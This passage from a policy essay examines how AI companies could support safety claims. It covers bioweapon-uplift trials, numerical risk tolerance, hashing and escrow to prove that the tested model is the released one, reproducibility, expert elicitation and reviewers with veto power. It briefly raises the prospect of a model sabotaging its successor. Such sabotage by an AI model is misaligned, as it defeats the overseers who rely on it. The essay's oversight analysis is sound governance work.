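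Time is a more serious objection for the large companies. The published trial lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared nearly six months after it ended. The same laboratory would need four or five rounds to handle 634 people, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. Even if several laboratories worked in parallel, recruiting participants, running the trial and analysing the results would still take months.

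Companies could avoid repeating the trial for every release by jointly funding one that runs all year with the most capable models available. A company could then rely on the results for any model that is clearly weaker at the relevant tasks than the models tested. A start-up with a weak model would only need to show that it is weaker. A company whose model is stronger than any in the trial couldn't yet claim that the model gives little help, and would have to rely on its safeguards in the meantime.

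Such a trial would need tighter control over which models people use. Hong and colleagues gave participants several companies' models and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. That was a realistic way to study what AI can do for a novice, but it can't support a claim about any single model.

A more sensitive endpoint, such as the number of steps each participant completes, would also help. Few people in either group finished in the study by Hong and colleagues, but the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Counting completed steps provides some information about everyone, including those who fail. It shouldn't replace the main endpoint, because someone who completes half the steps still has no virus, but it could give an early warning that a later model is getting close to helping people finish.

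### How much risk is too much

The limit of 2 in the restated claim is a judgement about how much danger people should accept. Aviation sets its limit at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators also put numbers on risk. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve AI frameworks stated a tolerable risk as both a probability and a severity. In its framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state how likely such harm would have to be for the company to hold a model back.

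A stated tolerance for added risk would determine the pass mark. Suppose that twenty groups of novices try to make a biological weapon each year, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is then about one in 5,000. A model that doubled their chances would add another one in 5,000. If people were willing to accept an added risk of one in 10,000, the most a model could be allowed to multiply those chances would have to fall from 2 to 1.5. A trial that could rule out a 1.5-fold increase would need about 1,350 people in each arm.

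These inputs are invented, and real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Critics of numerical limits reasonably worry that a figure such as one in 10,000 looks more scientific than it is. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that if the company doesn't set its tolerance openly, it sets it implicitly through the protections it chooses, and outsiders then can't tell when it has relaxed the standard. The company can publish a range instead of a single figure. If its decision depends on which figure in that range is used, readers will know that the evidence hasn't settled the question.

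The standard should require stronger evidence where a false claim would do more harm, so not every claim would need a trial with hundreds of people. Aviation authorities demand much stronger evidence for flight-control software than for seat-back screens. An AI company could support a claim about ordinary factual errors with a benchmark and user reports. To support a claim that its safeguards stop serious hackers, it should have skilled people attack the complete system. Claims about harms that could kill thousands of people would need the company's strongest evidence and outside verification.

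Matching evidence to severity also limits the burden on small developers, because most of their models can't do much harm. A small company whose model could help someone make a virus should meet the same standard as a large one, since the harm to victims would be the same. Governments could help pay for a shared trial, but shouldn't lower the pass mark.

### Proving that the tested model is the released one

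Aircraft makers have to show that the aircraft they deliver match the design the regulator approved. AI companies often test snapshots that differ from the final model, and they can change a model after release without changing its name. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders can't confirm that the model they use is the one the company tested, or that the company's transcripts are complete. Tang proposed a remedy in August 2026.

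The company would first publish a hash for each version it deploys. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the model's weights would change it. The company would also make the model deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output and an outsider can replay a test.

It would then run the system-card tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program ran there. The environment would keep a complete record that nobody could alter.

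Finally, the company would place an identical copy of the model in escrow and commit in advance to when it will reveal the copy. Tang suggests revealing it once public models are ahead of it on every risk the company tracks. Anyone could then recompute the hash and check the old transcripts. Before the reveal, cryptographic proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular outputs, without exposing its weights.

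Tang's proposal would make it much harder to test one model and release another. The hash would also have to cover filters, hidden instructions and tools, because a company can alter a product's behavior without changing the weights. A company could still run the tests privately and make the official record only once it knew the model would pass. The final check might come years after any harm, or never, and until it happens the proposal would mainly deter lying.

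Parts of the technology exist. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype meant to let users verify that the model they are using has been audited. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has committed to developing a way to sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights. It also warns that methods relying on secure chips require trust in whoever designs and makes the chips.

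### Letting others repeat the test

In most sciences, researchers can catch mistakes by repeating each other's experiments. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most important AI safety claims often rest on the least reproducible evidence. In May 2026, the Oxford researchers asked NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to change its rules. They list what others would need to check five types of claim.

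| Type of claim | Example | What others need |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, judging method, scoring rubric and model version |
| Alignment improvement | Training cuts toxic outputs by 80% | The training setup, reward model, test software and original model |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no dangerous uplift above a threshold | The testers' protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, and the scope of the tests |
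| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the rubric and the model version |
| Summary of risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, method and scoring criteria, and the raters' qualifications |

Authors would list every safety claim in their paper and state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards, and how uncertain the results are. They would normally publish everything needed to repeat the tests.

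Where publishing some of this material would create a real risk, Vishwarupe and colleagues would have the authors show it confidentially to a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes. Panel members would serve fixed terms and stand aside if they had worked with the authors in the past five years. Medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already handle confidential material in a similar way.

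If even a confidential panel can't see the evidence for a claim, the company could still mention the claim, but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. This is the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company could keep a dangerous test to itself but would then have to make a weaker claim.

The rule could be hard on honest companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that some material might be too dangerous even for confidential review, such as live tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. A company could run such a test well and still be unable to use the result. A government body with the right clearances could review the material, but the public would then have to trust that body.

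The proposal covers only conference papers, but companies make most of their release claims in system cards and won't delay a launch for peer review. The confidential panel would handle at most five papers a year in its pilot. Repeating a bad test also doesn't fix it, since a second team that asked Anthropic's staff the same poorly worded survey question might well get the same uninformative answer. A regulator could still apply the proposal's disclosure levels to system cards, where they would do more good.

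### Judgement that someone can score later

Some questions, such as whether a model would sabotage its successor in two years' time, have no adequate test. For these, companies will have to ask experts. Structured expert elicitation is a set of methods for doing so carefully, and engineers have used it to study nuclear accidents that are too rare for ordinary statistics.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is similar, but the experts talk to each other before revising. Both collect the first estimates before a senior or confident person can influence the others. Roger Cooke's classical model adds questions whose answers the organisers already know, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them.

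Under these methods, Anthropic would have chosen a panel that included outsiders for its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, named the panelists to a reviewer and disclosed their ties to the company. Each expert would have given a probability, a range and reasons without seeing the others' answers. Everyone, including the eleven people whose answers were reassuring, would then have joined the discussion and revised their estimates in private. Anthropic would have published both rounds.

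The method for combining the answers also has to be fixed beforehand. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 2% and a sixth puts it at 60%. The median is 2% and the average is nearly 12%. If the company's limit is 5%, it could release the model using the median but not using the average. The sixth expert may know something that the others don't, so the company should publish that expert's reasons and explain why it did or didn't accept them.

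Dissenters may fear for their jobs, as some former OpenAI researchers say their old colleagues do. A company can protect them by publishing the estimates without names, as long as an outside reviewer knows who made each one.

Probabilities also let others check the experts' forecasts later. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two experts give chances of 10% and 40% that a model will complete at least fifteen of twenty new research tasks. If it does, they score 0.81 and 0.36. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Both experts could have ticked "less than 50% likely" in Anthropic's survey, and nobody could then have distinguished their records.

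One forecast is weak evidence of an expert's forecasting skill, so companies would need to ask many questions that resolve within months. Forecasting these well wouldn't prove that someone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it would be better evidence than a job title.

The published laboratory trial offers a rare chance to compare experts' forecasts about biological risk with actual results. In a companion study, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12.0% of participants would succeed without AI and 27.0% with it. They expected about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group to succeed, but four did. Their forecast for the internet group was much closer: they expected about nine people to succeed, and five did.

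In this case the experts greatly overestimated the danger, which is a good reason to run trials where possible and to distrust confident estimates that nobody has checked, including reassuring ones from company staff. The result also partly answers the complaint that probabilities give opinions a false precision, because everyone can see how far off a numerical forecast of 27% was.

### A reviewer who can say no

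A standard should name a reviewer who doesn't answer to the people launching the product, and let that reviewer block the release. Drug regulators, for example, can refuse to approve a medicine. Hatheway argued in May 2026, when the White House was considering federal reviews of new models, that reviewing a model without consequence isn't meaningful oversight. Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell from the companies' frameworks who inside the company had the final decision or a veto.

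Amodei of Anthropic has asked for something close to this. In a June 2026 essay that Coin Insider quotes, he compared AI models to aeroplanes and wrote that the release of those that don't meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". His support is notable because the rule would apply to his own company, though large companies can cope with such rules more easily than new rivals.

The reviewer would need money and staff. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting and puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too small for systematic assessments. At the pay assumed above, paying the participants in about six trials of 634 people each would use the whole budget.

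A reviewer with a veto may also be too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster but hardly notice the benefits lost when it delays a model. It should therefore have to meet deadlines and give written reasons for a refusal, and the company should be able to appeal.

A reviewer shouldn't let strengths in one part of a safety claim make up for a missing part. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, scores the documents behind a claim in eight categories, including the threat, the evidence, the safeguards and who can challenge the conclusion. The weights add up to 100, with 12 points for the threshold and decision rule, so a document with neither would still score 88 if it had full marks everywhere else. Samadi calls the weights approximate and reports confidence in the evidence separately, which helps, but a reviewer deciding on a release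 should treat a missing decision rule as a reason to refuse.

### Withdrawing a claim that fails

Approval can't be permanent, because people keep finding new ways to use a model. Aviation authorities require reports of serious incidents and can ground an aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. AI companies would need similar duties, which depend on clear definitions. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, even though it places separate duties on developers of the underlying models.

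A company could avoid much of the argument by stating in advance what would end its claim. The restated claim about novices might lapse after a year, or sooner if the company changed the model, if someone released a tool that made the model much better at laboratory work, or if the interval from a new trial reached 2. The company would then have to add safeguards or restrict access by a fixed date, unless the reviewer accepted new evidence. A company that plans to publish a model's weights should need stronger evidence, because it couldn't restrict access later.

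Companies should also have to report near misses, because other companies may have the same weakness. Companies should be penalized for hiding incidents, but they will report more candidly if reporting one promptly doesn't automatically bring a penalty.
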